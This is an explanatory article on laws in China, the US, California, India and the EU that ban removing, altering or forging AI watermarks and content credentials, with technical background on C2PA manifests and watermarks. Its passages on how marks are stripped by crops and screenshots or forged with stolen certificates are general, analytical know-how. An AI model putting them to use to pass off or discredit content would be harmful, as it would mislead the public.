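# Legal bans on removing or tampering with AI watermarks and content credentials

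## What the marks are and how they are lost or faked

Some laws and bills forbid people to delete, alter or forge marks, which are signs that an AI system made a piece of content or records of where the content came from. Marks range from a caption on a picture to a signed record inside a file. China's labeling Measures of 2025, which are in force, contain such a ban. The COPIED Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2024 and again in 2025, would create one in the United States. In public debate, people tend to call every mark a watermark. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 legislative and policy documents from the US and the EU and found the terminology inconsistent. This matters because different marks fail in different ways, and a ban that suits one may do little to protect another.

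### One picture, three marks

A picture made with Google's Gemini app has three marks. The first is a small sparkle in the bottom-right corner, which the technology site tbreak describes as the stamp that Google's current models put on their output. The second is SynthID, Google's watermark, a signal in the pixels that is invisible to people and designed to be hard to remove. The third is a manifest, a signed record in the file of where the picture came from. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced the first of these manifests in November 2025.

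The sparkle is what the Chinese rules call an explicit label, a notice that people can see or hear. The manifest fits their description of an implicit label, a mark in the file's data that people do not readily notice. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* reports that since August 2026 users have been able to switch off the sparkle, except in countries whose law requires it, while SynthID and the metadata stay in place. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* says that Google's video editor, Flow, applies visible marks automatically in India, South Korea and Vietnam. This example assumes that the user leaves the sparkle on.

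The user first crops the picture. If the crop removes the corner, it also removes the explicit label. The watermark is still in the remaining pixels and a detector can probably find it, though OpenAI, whose images also carry SynthID, lists cropping among the changes that can degrade a watermark. Editing software that supports the standard can write a new manifest that records the crop and keeps the earlier history. Other software may drop the old manifest or leave it in the file, where it no longer matches the picture.

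A screenshot leaves the manifest behind, because the phone or computer makes a new file from what is on the display. A watermark is more likely to survive, because its signal is part of what the screen shows. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as a reason for using metadata and watermarks together. An explicit label also survives if it is still in view.

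Then the user posts the screenshot on a social network. Upload systems commonly compress and resize pictures, which can further weaken the watermark, and they often discard metadata. The original file might also have lost its metadata if the user had posted it instead. LinkedIn reads manifests and shows a "cr" pin on pictures that have a valid one. But according to IPTC (2026), a news industry standards body, the copy that LinkedIn displays no longer contains the metadata, so a reader cannot check that copy with a separate tool.

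The picture that reaches the public has no visible label or manifest, though it may still carry a watermark that only the right detector can find. The user may only have wanted a tidier picture.

### How a manifest works

Manifests, known publicly as Content Credentials, follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a white paper on common questions, C2PA (2025) divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about the file. The standard lists twenty kinds and requires two: a record of actions such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding, which ties the manifest to one exact file. The claim connects the assertions to the signer, and the signature seals the manifest.

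The hard binding uses a cryptographic hash. A hash function H turns a file x of any size into a short string H(x), and in practice nobody can find a second file that gives the same string. The signing software computes H(x) and writes it into the manifest. A checking program later computes H(x′) for the file it is given, x′. If H(x′) differs from H(x), the file has changed. Altering a single pixel is enough to change the hash.

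The software or camera signs the claim with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from a recognized authority links that public key to a named signer, using the same system that browsers use to check websites. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. A manifest should also carry a time-stamp from a trusted third party, because without one it becomes invalid when the certificate expires. It can also list "ingredients", such as a source photograph, a clip within a longer film or the prompt that someone gave an AI system.

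If every check succeeds, the reader knows who signed the manifest and that neither the manifest nor the picture has changed since. Under C2PA's current rules, only hardware and software tools sign manifests, as IPTC explains, and a newspaper that wants to put its own name to a photograph needs a second certificate for a separate identity statement. The credentials might not name the person who typed the prompt into Gemini.

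C2PA states in its explainer that it does not judge whether signed statements are true. The cryptography can assure readers that the signed information is what the signer put there. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) goes too far in saying that it can assure them the information is accurate. Someone with a stolen certificate could validly sign a statement that a synthetic picture came from a camera. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), works through such a case. Its defence is a trust list that promptly drops compromised signers, which helps only after somebody has noticed and reported the theft.

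### Finding a lost manifest

C2PA's designers expected manifests to go missing. IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design" because many tools discard it for legitimate reasons. The remedy is a soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint that lets a checker find the manifest after it has been separated from the file. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls credentials with a soft binding "durable".

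With a watermark, the provider embeds an identifier in the picture before release and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Someone who has a copy of the picture without its manifest can run a detector to read the identifier, then use it to retrieve the manifest from the repository. A fingerprint requires no change to the picture. Software computes it from the content and searches a registry for a near match, since small edits barely change the fingerprint. However, the checker has to know where to look. C2PA's list of soft-binding methods had 53 entries in September 2026, 44 of them watermarks, and IPTC notes that the standard requires a checker to try every watermarking system on the list.

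Soft bindings are more durable than signatures but less certain. Susser and colleagues call signatures and watermarks functionally opposite because a signature should break when the content changes and a watermark should survive. An AI watermark detector calculates how probable the observed pattern would be in content without a watermark, and treats a very low probability as evidence that one is there. Fingerprint searches produce more false matches as the registry grows. If the chance of a false match is p for each comparison and the registry holds N items, a search yields about N × p false matches on average. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) write in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a service with millions of items needs a p of one in ten million or lower. At exactly that rate, a registry of ten million would still produce about one false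 match per search.

Watermark detectors also find marks that aren't there. In the same tests, the error-correcting detector of TrustMark, an open watermark from Adobe, reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of pictures that had none, depending on the variant. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise checkers to test for the specific identifier they expect. A false match links a picture to the history of a different one, even though nobody has forged anything.

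The hash in a recovered manifest belongs to the original file, so the comparison fails after a crop, a screenshot or a recompression. Young and colleagues listed 60 possible combinations of results from checks of the manifest, watermark and fingerprint. They found that 20 justify high confidence, all of which require an exact hash match, and they suggest that public tools consider showing only those results. A recovered manifest for the Gemini picture on the social network would therefore be a useful lead for an investigator, but not proof about the copy that people are looking at.

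### Removal, alteration, forging and stripping

The simplest case that legislators address is the deliberate removal of a mark. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis" also prohibit concealing a mark, according to Young and colleagues, which has the same effect for viewers. People can also remove marks for honest reasons, though the technical act is the same as when a fraudster hides a picture's origin. IPTC advises news publishers to strip every existing manifest at the moment of publication and sign a new one that holds only what they are willing to stand behind, because the old records may reveal where and when a vulnerable source was filming.

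Alteration leaves a mark in place but changes the information in it, for instance by giving an old photograph of a disaster a new date. Ordinary unsigned metadata, such as the Exif data that cameras write, has no protection against this. In a signed manifest, changing the date invalidates the signature, so a checker will detect the change.

Forging means attaching a false mark, either to pass AI content off as genuine or to pass genuine content off as AI. Some marks are harder to forge than others. Anyone can copy a visible label onto a picture where it does not belong. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* said in 2024 that people can remove signed metadata but "cannot easily fake or alter" it.

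Young and colleagues describe a different deception, in which an attacker uses an AI editor to make a trivial change to an authentic photograph. The editor accurately records that it used AI, and a viewer who sees only a short notice to that effect may dismiss the whole photograph as fake. A ban on false marks seems unlikely to cover this, because every mark on the picture is true.

Stripping is the loss of provenance metadata when someone uploads, converts or copies a file. It is mostly accidental, as with the screenshot above, but a person could take the same screenshot deliberately to remove the manifest, and the resulting file may look no different. To separate the two cases, drafters need an intent requirement, a rule about what a person must know or intend for the removal to be unlawful.

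### What a missing mark shows

For now, the absence of a mark reveals very little about whether a picture is genuine or AI-generated, because most genuine pictures never had one and some AI systems don't attach one. Young and colleagues expect that most files will have no manifest, readable watermark or fingerprint on record until C2PA's standard is more widespread.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems made 300 of every 1,000 pictures in circulation, that 270 of these originally had a mark, and that half of the 270 have since lost it. Of the 700 genuine pictures, 20 have credentials from a camera and the rest never had any. That leaves 845 unmarked pictures, of which 165, or about one in five, are AI-made and only 135 ever had a mark. In this example, an unmarked picture is somewhat less likely than the average picture to be AI-made, and much more likely never to have had a mark than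 to have lost one.

OpenAI applies the same caution in its public verification tool, which gives no definite conclusion when it finds no signal. C2PA likewise doesn't want people to judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has credentials. IPTC, by contrast, hopes that missing metadata will one day be a warning in itself. That would make removal less attractive, but Susser and colleagues point out that it would require provenance tools on all content, including genuine content, and hosts everywhere that preserve and read the records. Several camera makers now sell models that can sign their pictures, but a witness with an older phone would still come under suspicion.

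### Why legislators add a ban to a duty to label

A duty to label applies to whoever supplies the AI system. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, and since December 2, 2026 this applies even to systems that were on the market before August 2, as Kazempourradi and colleagues explain. A provider can fully meet such a duty when its system produces a picture, but the duty does not apply to the people and companies who later crop, screenshot or upload it.

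Lawmakers can respond by asking for tougher marks. As Young and colleagues summarized it in January 2026, California's AI Transparency Act calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as this is technically feasible. They argue that it is not feasible. In their comparison, signed metadata resists forgery but is lost in routine handling by platforms, while watermarks survive that handling but can be forged. Using both covers these weaknesses, but the marks remain vulnerable to deliberate removal.

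The other response is to regulate what happens to the content afterwards. Fábrega and colleagues found two demands in US and EU policy documents: that AI providers must add watermarks and that no one should remove them. A ban on removal can apply to users, platforms and sellers of removal tools (software or services that delete or disguise marks). It can also apply to a newsroom that removes marks from its files to protect a source, unless the law includes an exception.

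## When removing or forging a mark is unlawful

Chinese and US lawmakers use different intent requirements to separate honest removals from dishonest ones. China prohibits malicious removal. In the US, the proposed COPIED Act would prohibit removal linked to an unfair or deceptive practice, and existing copyright law prohibits removal linked to copyright infringement.

### China: malicious tampering

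Four Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the Measures in March 2025, and they took effect on September 1 of that year. Under Article 10, no organization or individual may "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the labels that the Measures provide for, according to the English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws. The word translated as "fabricate" is the ordinary Chinese word for forging. The article also bans supplying tools for these acts and harming other people's lawful rights through improper labeling.

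The ban covers explicit labels, the metadata AI services must add and, apparently, the watermarks the Measures encourage but do not require. It does not seem to cover the credentials a camera writes into a genuine photograph, because those are not labels for AI-generated content.

China has required prominent labels on some synthetic audio and video since January 2020 (Qian, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, 2026). The direct predecessor of Article 10 is Article 18 of the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for using AI to generate or edit text, sound, images and virtual scenes. Article 18 forbids anyone to use "technical measures" to delete, alter or conceal a label (AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). The 2025 Measures added forging to the list and appear to have narrowed the ban to malicious acts.

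It is less clear whether the Measures narrowed the 2022 ban. Qian writes that the Measures implement the 2022 rules and do not replace them, so Article 18 is still in force. Article 18 also ranks higher than the Measures. In a question-and-answer text published with the notice that issued them, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China calls the Measures a "normative document", and such documents rank below departmental rules like those of 2022. A strict official could argue that someone who deleted a label with software, but without malice, complied with Article 10 of the Measures and still broke Article 18. It seems more natural to read the Measures as a guide to how regulators intend to apply the older ban, but neither document settles the point.

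Neither document defines "malicious". Article 3 of the Measures defines only AI-generated content and the two kinds of label. When asked what the Measures require of people's labeling conduct, the CAC official in the question-and-answer text repeated Article 10 almost word for word. Malice could mean intent to deceive, intent to cause harm, or just deliberate removal without a good reason. A designer who deletes a label because it spoils a poster would be safe under the first two readings but perhaps not under the third. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law article on labeling duties, criticizes the Measures for inconsistent standards and for having no rules on remedies, and calls for clear principles on incorrect labels.

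The Measures set no penalty of their own, because China's Administrative Penalty Law does not allow normative documents like them to create penalties. Under Article 13, the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities instead deal with violations according to "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules". Article 22 of the 2022 rules also refers to other laws and gives no amounts. Its general penalty clause names service providers and their technology suppliers, but not users. Under the same article, the police can impose sanctions for conduct that violates public security rules, and crimes lead to prosecution. An ordinary person who deletes a label therefore seems most at risk when the deletion is part of more serious wrongdoing. This fits Qian's report that the police have concentrated on people who use AI to produce fake news, rather than on labeling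 as such.

Article 9 also lets users lawfully obtain AI content without an explicit label by asking the AI service for an unlabeled copy. The service may agree once its user agreement has made clear that the user is responsible for labeling the content and for how they use it. It must then keep logs for at least six months, including, in the Chinese text, information about who received the content. The CAC presents this exemption as a response to the needs of industry. According to Qian, the implicit label has to stay in the file. Qian also describes how ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina sells label-free output as part of a premium plan, while free users get labeled output.

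The user must still declare the content and add an explicit label before publishing it. So a designer can legally keep an unlabeled picture on a computer, but breaks the rule by posting it without a declaration. The duty to declare is in the first paragraph of Article 10 and has no malice requirement. A breach is therefore much easier to prove than malicious deletion, because a regulator needs to show only that AI made the picture and that the user did not declare it.

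### The COPIED Act: removal that serves a deception

Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich first introduced the COPIED Act on July 11, 2024. The law firm Mintz, in *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce Bill to Address AI Deepfakes*, judged it unlikely to pass in that Congress, and it did not. The same senators reintroduced it on April 9, 2025, as S. 1396. Section 6(b)(1) of the U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) would forbid knowingly removing, altering, tampering with or disabling provenance information "in furtherance of" an unfair or deceptive practice that involves or affects commerce.

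The word "knowingly" excludes accidental stripping, and the rest of the intent requirement excludes much deliberate removal. The phrase "unfair or deceptive" comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main US consumer protection statute. Under that statute, a practice is deceptive, roughly, if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. A newsroom that removes a manifest to protect a source is not misleading consumers in this way, nor is someone who deletes metadata from a family photograph for privacy. The sponsors' summary is much broader than the bill's text. It describes a ban on "anyone" interfering with provenance information, but the bill would apply a rule without an intent requirement only to large platforms.

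Deceptive commercial practices are already unlawful, whether or not anyone has tampered with a mark. For a dishonest seller, the bill would mainly add a second violation and let more people bring a case.

One of these is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would treat tampering as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, with penalties under the FTC Act. State attorneys general could sue in federal court on behalf of their residents for damages, restitution or an order to stop the tampering. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and they could not sue a defendant over a violation the FTC was already pursuing.

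Owners of "covered content" could also sue if the content had provenance information attached. The bill defines covered content as a digital representation of any work of authorship that copyright law describes, such as an article, a song or a photograph. An owner would have four years to sue after discovering the violation and could win an injunction, compensatory damages and legal costs. The bill sets no fixed sum per violation, so an owner seeking damages would have to prove a loss. A customer fooled by a picture could not sue under the bill and would depend on the FTC or the state to act.

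The bill has made little progress. On August 12, 2026, *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), a tracker from IPO, an association of intellectual property owners, showed it still in the Senate Commerce Committee, with two cosponsors and no companion bill in the House. In November, the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) and Giella's Newsweek article *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026) still listed it among this Congress's proposals. Both present it as a bill about AI training, because another of its provisions would require an owner's consent before anyone trained a commercial AI system on content that carries provenance information. That provision is far more contentious than the ban on tampering. This Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills not enacted by then will generally need to be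 reintroduced, according to IPO's *Key IP Issues Continue to Advance Amid a Compressed Legislative Calendar*.

### Copyright law: removal that helps infringement

The sponsors justify the ban partly by stating, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*, that "there is no law that prohibits removing, disabling, or tampering with" provenance information. That claim is too broad, because section 1202 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, *Integrity of copyright management information*, has protected some of the same information under another name since 1998.

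Copyright management information identifies a copyrighted work. It often includes the title, the author's name and the terms of use, as Authors Alliance's *Copyright Management Information, 1202(b), and AI* (2024) explains. A manifest that names the photographer and sets out a license holds the same kind of information in a newer format. Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering this information without permission from the copyright owner or the law. The person must also know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. Section 1202(a) covers false information, and requires that the person both know it is false and intend to help or hide infringement.

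This link to infringement is hard to prove when software drops metadata automatically. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose property-listing software had removed metadata from their pictures. They lost because they could not show that the company knew or had reason to know that the removal would help anyone infringe. Vondran (2026), a copyright lawyer, describes the decision in *Why Stevens v. CoreLogic Changed DMCA §1202 Litigation* as a dramatic narrowing of such claims.

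The statute was also written for purposes that a label saying AI made a picture does not serve. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, describes it as a way to help rightsholders spot possible infringement and to encourage licensing, and argues against turning it into a general right to be credited. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, traces it to a wish to keep users informed of the terms attached to a work.

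The sponsors' statement is therefore wrong about some provenance information but largely right about AI labels. Section 1202 already prohibits deleting a photographer's name from a manifest in order to sell pirated copies. It probably does not prohibit deleting "made with AI" from a wholly synthetic picture, because the label contains no title, author or terms of use, and there may be no copyright in the picture to infringe.

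### What the COPIED text may miss

The COPIED Act is only a bill, so no court has interpreted it, and this is one reading of its text. The bill defines content provenance information as "state-of-the-art, machine-readable information" about the origin and history of digital content. A manifest clearly qualifies. A watermark probably does, though a defendant could argue that a signal meaning only "AI made this" documents the content's origin but not its history. A caption or the sparkle on a Gemini picture does not seem to qualify, because it is meant for people to see. If so, cropping out the sparkle to deceive customers would fall outside section 6(b)(1), even though it is the mark most viewers notice.

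The bill may also fail to cover some forgeries. Its four verbs, remove, alter, tamper with and disable, all apply to a mark that already exists. Rewriting a camera's manifest counts as altering it, but attaching a false statement of camera origin to an unmarked synthetic picture is not obviously any of the four. By contrast, Article 10 of the Chinese Measures and section 1202(a) both expressly address false information.

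Private lawsuits may also be unavailable for wholly AI-made content, which is what people worry about most. US courts have not recognized copyright in works without a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the leading case on AI-made art. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Copyright Office's position is that prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output. If that is right, a wholly AI-made picture is not a "work of authorship", so nobody can sue as the owner of covered content. A person who arranged or substantially reworked AI material might still be able to sue, since copyright can protect the human contribution. The Copyright Office has registered hundreds of such works, and a pending case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, could change which works qualify.

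The ban on removal seems to cover more than copyrighted content. Section 6(b)(1) refers to provenance information in general and does not mention covered content, so the FTC and the states could presumably enforce it for a wholly synthetic picture even when no private owner could. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI and copyright, reads the whole Act as limited to copyrighted content, which seems too strong for this ban.

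The bill would require the makers of AI tools to let users include provenance information, and to make it hard to remove once included. A dishonest user could decline the option and have no mark to remove. The ban also applies to the person who removes a mark, but does not clearly apply to a seller who finds an already stripped picture and uses it to mislead buyers. Section 1202 goes further because it also covers people who distribute a work knowing that somebody has removed its copyright information without permission, provided that the link to infringement is there.

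### Four cases

The table applies the three tests to four situations. It assumes that the Chinese Measures apply to the mark and that the COPIED Act has become law as written.

| Case | China, Article 10 | COPIED Act, section 6(b)(1) | US copyright law, section 1202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller deletes the AI label from a fake product photo | Unlawful | Unlawful if the label was machine-readable; probably not if it was only visible | Probably lawful, unless the deletion hides the copying of someone's work |
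| A designer crops a label away by accident | Lawful, but the designer must declare the content when publishing it | Lawful | Lawful |
| Someone puts an AI label on a genuine news photo | Probably unlawful if done to discredit the photo | Probably lawful if the photo had no mark before | Almost always lawful |
| A researcher removes a watermark to test it | Probably lawful, with some risk | Lawful | Lawful if the researcher may use the test images |

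The seller is the easiest case in China, because deleting a label to fool buyers is malicious on any plausible reading. In the United States, the result depends on which mark the picture had. If it had only a caption, the FTC could still pursue the misleading advertisement under its existing powers. Section 1202 would be relevant only if, for example, the seller made the fake from a photographer's picture and deleted the photographer's name along with the AI label.

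The designer's accident does not meet any of the three intent requirements. The only doubt is under China's 2022 rules, because cropping in an editing program could count as a technical measure that deletes a label. But the rules ban using technical measures "to delete" a label, which suggests that deletion has to be the aim.

The laws differ most on the false label on the news photo. Article 10 prohibits malicious forging, and its separate ban on harming others through improper labeling does not include the word "maliciously". A defendant could argue that a label on a genuine photograph is not one of the labels that the Measures provide for, but the photographer could still rely on the improper labeling clause. That clause might also cover someone who makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that a truthful AI label discredits it. The COPIED Act would apply more readily if the photo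 already had a manifest and the forger changed it. Even then, the change would have to serve a deceptive practice in commerce, and an attempt to discredit a photo for political reasons might not qualify. Under section 1202, an AI label is unlikely to count as copyright information, and the person who attached it would also need to intend to help or hide infringement.

The researcher acts knowingly but deceives no customers. The COPIED Act's express exception for security research covers only platforms, and an individual would not need one. China's rules have no research exception, so the researcher would depend on officials to accept that the test was not malicious and to refrain from applying the 2022 ban literally. A researcher who then published the code would also have to consider Article 10's ban on supplying tools.

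## What is asked of platforms and of people who supply removal tools

Platforms handle far more marked content than any individual, and their upload systems routinely strip metadata. The COPIED Act therefore has a stricter rule for large platforms than for everyone else, and China, India and California also have platform rules. Lawmakers have paid much less attention to people who supply removal tools, and only China's Measures expressly forbid supplying them.

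### The COPIED Act's platform rule

Section 6(b)(2) of the U.S. Senate bill would forbid large platforms from removing, altering, tampering with or disabling provenance information, or separating it from the content so that it "cannot be accessed by users of the platform". Unlike the rule for individuals, the platform rule requires neither knowledge nor a link to an unfair or deceptive practice, so a platform could break it by accident.

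The missing "knowingly" matters less for fines, because under the FTC Act the FTC can collect civil penalties for breaking a rule on deceptive practices only if the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited its conduct. But a court could still order an unwitting platform to stop, and a state could still seek damages.

The rule would cover any website or app available in the United States that has at least $50 million in annual revenue, or that had at least 25 million monthly active users in three or more of the 12 months before the violation. The bill lists social networks, video-sharing services, search engines and content aggregators as examples, but a large newspaper's website could also qualify on revenue alone. If so, a newsroom that strips a manifest to protect a source would not violate section 6(b)(1) but might violate section 6(b)(2).

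The only exception is for security research, which must be "necessary, proportionate, and limited to" improving the security of the platform itself. A platform could probably use this exception to test whether attackers can exploit the manifests in uploaded files, but it could not use it to delete a location from a user's photograph, even if the user asked. The word "separate" appears in the ban but not in the exception, which looks like a drafting slip.

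### When compression drops a manifest

Suppose someone uploads a photograph with a valid manifest to a covered platform. The platform's software makes a smaller copy to save bandwidth, and the copy has no manifest. Under section 6(b)(2), it is no defense that nobody intended to hide anything. Whether the platform violated that section depends on whether it "removed" the manifest or "separated" it.

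A platform that separates a manifest from its file complies as long as users can still reach the manifest, but one that removes it breaks the rule even if people can find the manifest elsewhere, because the condition about user access applies only to separation. The platform has a good argument that "remove" cannot cover every case in which a manifest leaves a file, since the access condition would then have no purpose. The most sensible reading is probably that a platform removes a manifest when it discards it and separates it when it keeps it somewhere else. But no court has considered the question, and a cautious platform would not rely on this reading.

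Soft binding, which uses a watermark or fingerprint to find a lost manifest, helps only if the court treats the case as separation. Even then, the watermark must survive the compression, and ordinary users need a way to read it. Young and colleagues consider recovery by watermark promising, but they want extra safeguards before anyone makes a watermark detector public, because attackers can exploit it. A lookup available only to investigators would not give "users of the platform" access. It would be simpler for the platform to save the manifest at upload and link to it beside the picture. Young and colleagues similarly recommend that social media sites let users download the complete manifest or explore it in other tools.

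Copying the old manifest into the compressed file would only partly solve the problem, because the manifest's hash would no longer match the picture and the FTC could argue that the platform had "disabled" the manifest. The platform could avoid this by signing a new manifest that records the compression and keeps the earlier history.

### China and India: platforms that add marks

Article 6 of China's Measures, in AGORA's translation, gives platforms more work but is easier on accidental stripping. A platform must check each file's metadata for an implicit label, and what it tells viewers depends on the evidence:

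- If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform adds a notice that it is AI-generated.
- If there is no such label but the user declares the content as AI-made, the notice warns that it may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected AI-generated content.

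In all of these cases, the platform must also write its own record into the metadata, with its name or code and a reference number for the content. A Chinese platform whose compression drops the original label can therefore still comply if it reads the label first and adds its own record to the compressed copy, although that copy may no longer show which AI service made the picture. AGORA's summary mentions a duty to preserve labels, but Article 6 does not expressly contain one, and Article 10 bans only malicious deletion.

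Article 6 works less well for a screenshot, which arrives without the original metadata. The platform must then rely on the user to disclose that the content is AI-generated, or detect this itself. The Measures do not specifically require platforms to look for watermarks, though a watermark could count as a trace of AI generation.

India's rules on synthetic audio and visual content took effect on February 20, 2026. According to SCC Online (2026), a platform that offers tools for making or modifying such content must label it, embed permanent metadata where technically feasible, and prevent users from removing, editing or hiding the label or metadata. Large social networks must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, verify the answers, and label synthetic uploads before publishing them.

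The Indian ban has no intent requirement, but it mainly concerns what platforms let other people do. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, describes it as a ban on "enabling" removal. It is unclear whether a platform breaks the ban when its own compression drops the metadata. The rules exclude good-faith compression and editing from the definition of synthetic content, provided that the changes do not materially alter the meaning. This keeps a genuine photograph from being treated as AI-made because a platform compressed it, but it does not seem to let the platform discard the metadata of AI-generated pictures.

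*India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, makes two objections to the ban. The first is that the rules do not require a signature or any other check on the metadata, so nobody can reliably tell whether someone has changed it. The second is that nobody has a lawful basis for redacting metadata that identifies a person. The required identifier refers to the platform's system, not the user, but WITNESS notes that nothing stops a government from making platforms match identifiers to accounts. That is a serious risk for a journalist who used AI to subtitle protest footage.

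### California: knowing removal, where avoidable

California's AI Transparency Act will apply to large platforms from January 1, 2027. The legislature added the platform duties in a 2025 bill, AB 853, and rewrote them in AB 2713, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must not, "to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" certain provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload, view or download there.

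The COPIED Act has neither qualification, but they may not excuse much when a platform removes metadata by compressing files. A platform's engineers generally know what their software does to metadata. The same section also requires the platform to detect provenance data in the content it distributes, so one that complies will usually know whether a particular photograph had a manifest. Software that can sign a new manifest for a compressed file already exists, which weakens the argument that preserving this data is infeasible. That argument is stronger for watermarks. State Senator Josh Becker, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), acknowledged that some marking methods cannot yet withstand compression or file conversion.

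The 2026 amendments also seem to cover soft binding, such as when a watermark links a picture to a manifest in an online repository. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) shows that the earlier text covered only data embedded in or attached to content. The new text adds data "otherwise associated with" the content. Becker's SB 1000, signed on the same day, dropped the requirement that provenance data be in the content or its metadata. Platforms must let users inspect the data covered, and can do so by providing a link.

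However, the ban on stripping has no exception for data that users can find elsewhere. LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin on copies that no longer contain the metadata, which might satisfy the duty to display but break the ban on stripping. The final text also covers downloads, so a platform that keeps the manifest on its own pages cannot knowingly strip it from the copy a user saves if it can feasibly avoid doing so.

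The 2025 text let platforms meet the inspection duty by offering a download of the content with its data attached. It was amended because copyright owners privately raised fears that these downloads would enable piracy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026). A platform can now offer the data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content, which should also make forging harder.

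California's law does more to protect privacy than India's rules or the COPIED Act. Its ban protects "system provenance data", which by definition cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, and platforms do not have to keep or display personal information. However, deleting a name from a signed manifest invalidates the signature, which the ban also protects. A platform that wants to protect a user's privacy may need to issue a new manifest without the name.

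The law applies to social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than 2 million monthly users, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). A newspaper's website would normally fall outside this definition. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. The text does not clearly settle how a court should count violations caused by a platform's faulty compression. If the court treated the fault as one continuing violation, a year of it would cost about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford. If the court counted every picture, the total would be far higher.

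### Who may supply a removal tool

Article 10 of China's Measures forbids anyone to provide tools or services for others to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal labels. It covers free software as well as paid services. The article is less clear about what the supplier must know. It can hardly be meant to ban photo editors, though any of them can crop out a label. The words "for others to carry out the malicious conduct" suggest that the tool must have a malicious purpose, or at least that the supplier must know about one. Some Chinese suppliers trade in removal tools despite the ban.

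The COPIED Act has no clause on tools. Someone who sells removal software but never handles the content seems to fall outside section 6(b)(1), because the customer removes the mark. A website that deletes marks from files on its own servers could be covered because it removes them itself, but the FTC would still have to show that it did so knowingly and in furtherance of a deceptive practice. Under an older FTC theory, independent of the bill, supplying others with the means to deceive consumers can itself be deceptive. The agency might be able to use that theory against a service that advertised its help in passing off fake product photos.

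California does not ban removal tools either. Its closest rule bars sites that host AI models for download from knowingly offering a generative system that adds no disclosures. In India, a website that deletes marks from users' files might count as an intermediary and so fall under the ban on enabling removal, but a program that people run on their own computers probably would not.

The EU puts the burden on whoever supplies the AI system. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to make their marking "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) explains that providers who sign the accompanying code of practice decide which attacks are plausible for each type of content and mark, and that the code encourages them to update that assessment often. The code is voluntary,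 but regulators would take it into account. Edwards, a scholar of internet law, concludes that a provider does not breach Article 50 merely because someone removes its mark, and that the developer of a removal tool does not breach the Act.

Article 7 of the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive requires member states to ban the removal of rights-management information when it is linked to infringement, and that link is much the same as the one in section 1202 in the United States. As in US law, a photographer's name and license in a manifest can count as rights-management information, but a watermark showing only that an AI system processed a text almost certainly does not.

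Article 7 also has no clause on tools. The directive's drafters could have included one, as they did in Article 6, which prohibits making and selling devices that defeat copy protection. An AI watermark does not prevent copying, so Article 6 should not apply to it. Edwards's view therefore seems right for AI marks. It is less certain for a tool that also deletes photographers' names, because some national laws may hold a supplier liable for knowingly helping customers infringe.

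Edwards considers two other ways to act against developers of removal tools. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to bypass its "systems or protective measures", so a developer who is also a customer could lose their account or be sued for breach of contract. In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply tools for hacking, but Edwards doubts that removing a watermark is hacking, and intent would be hard to prove.

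### The Claude watermark

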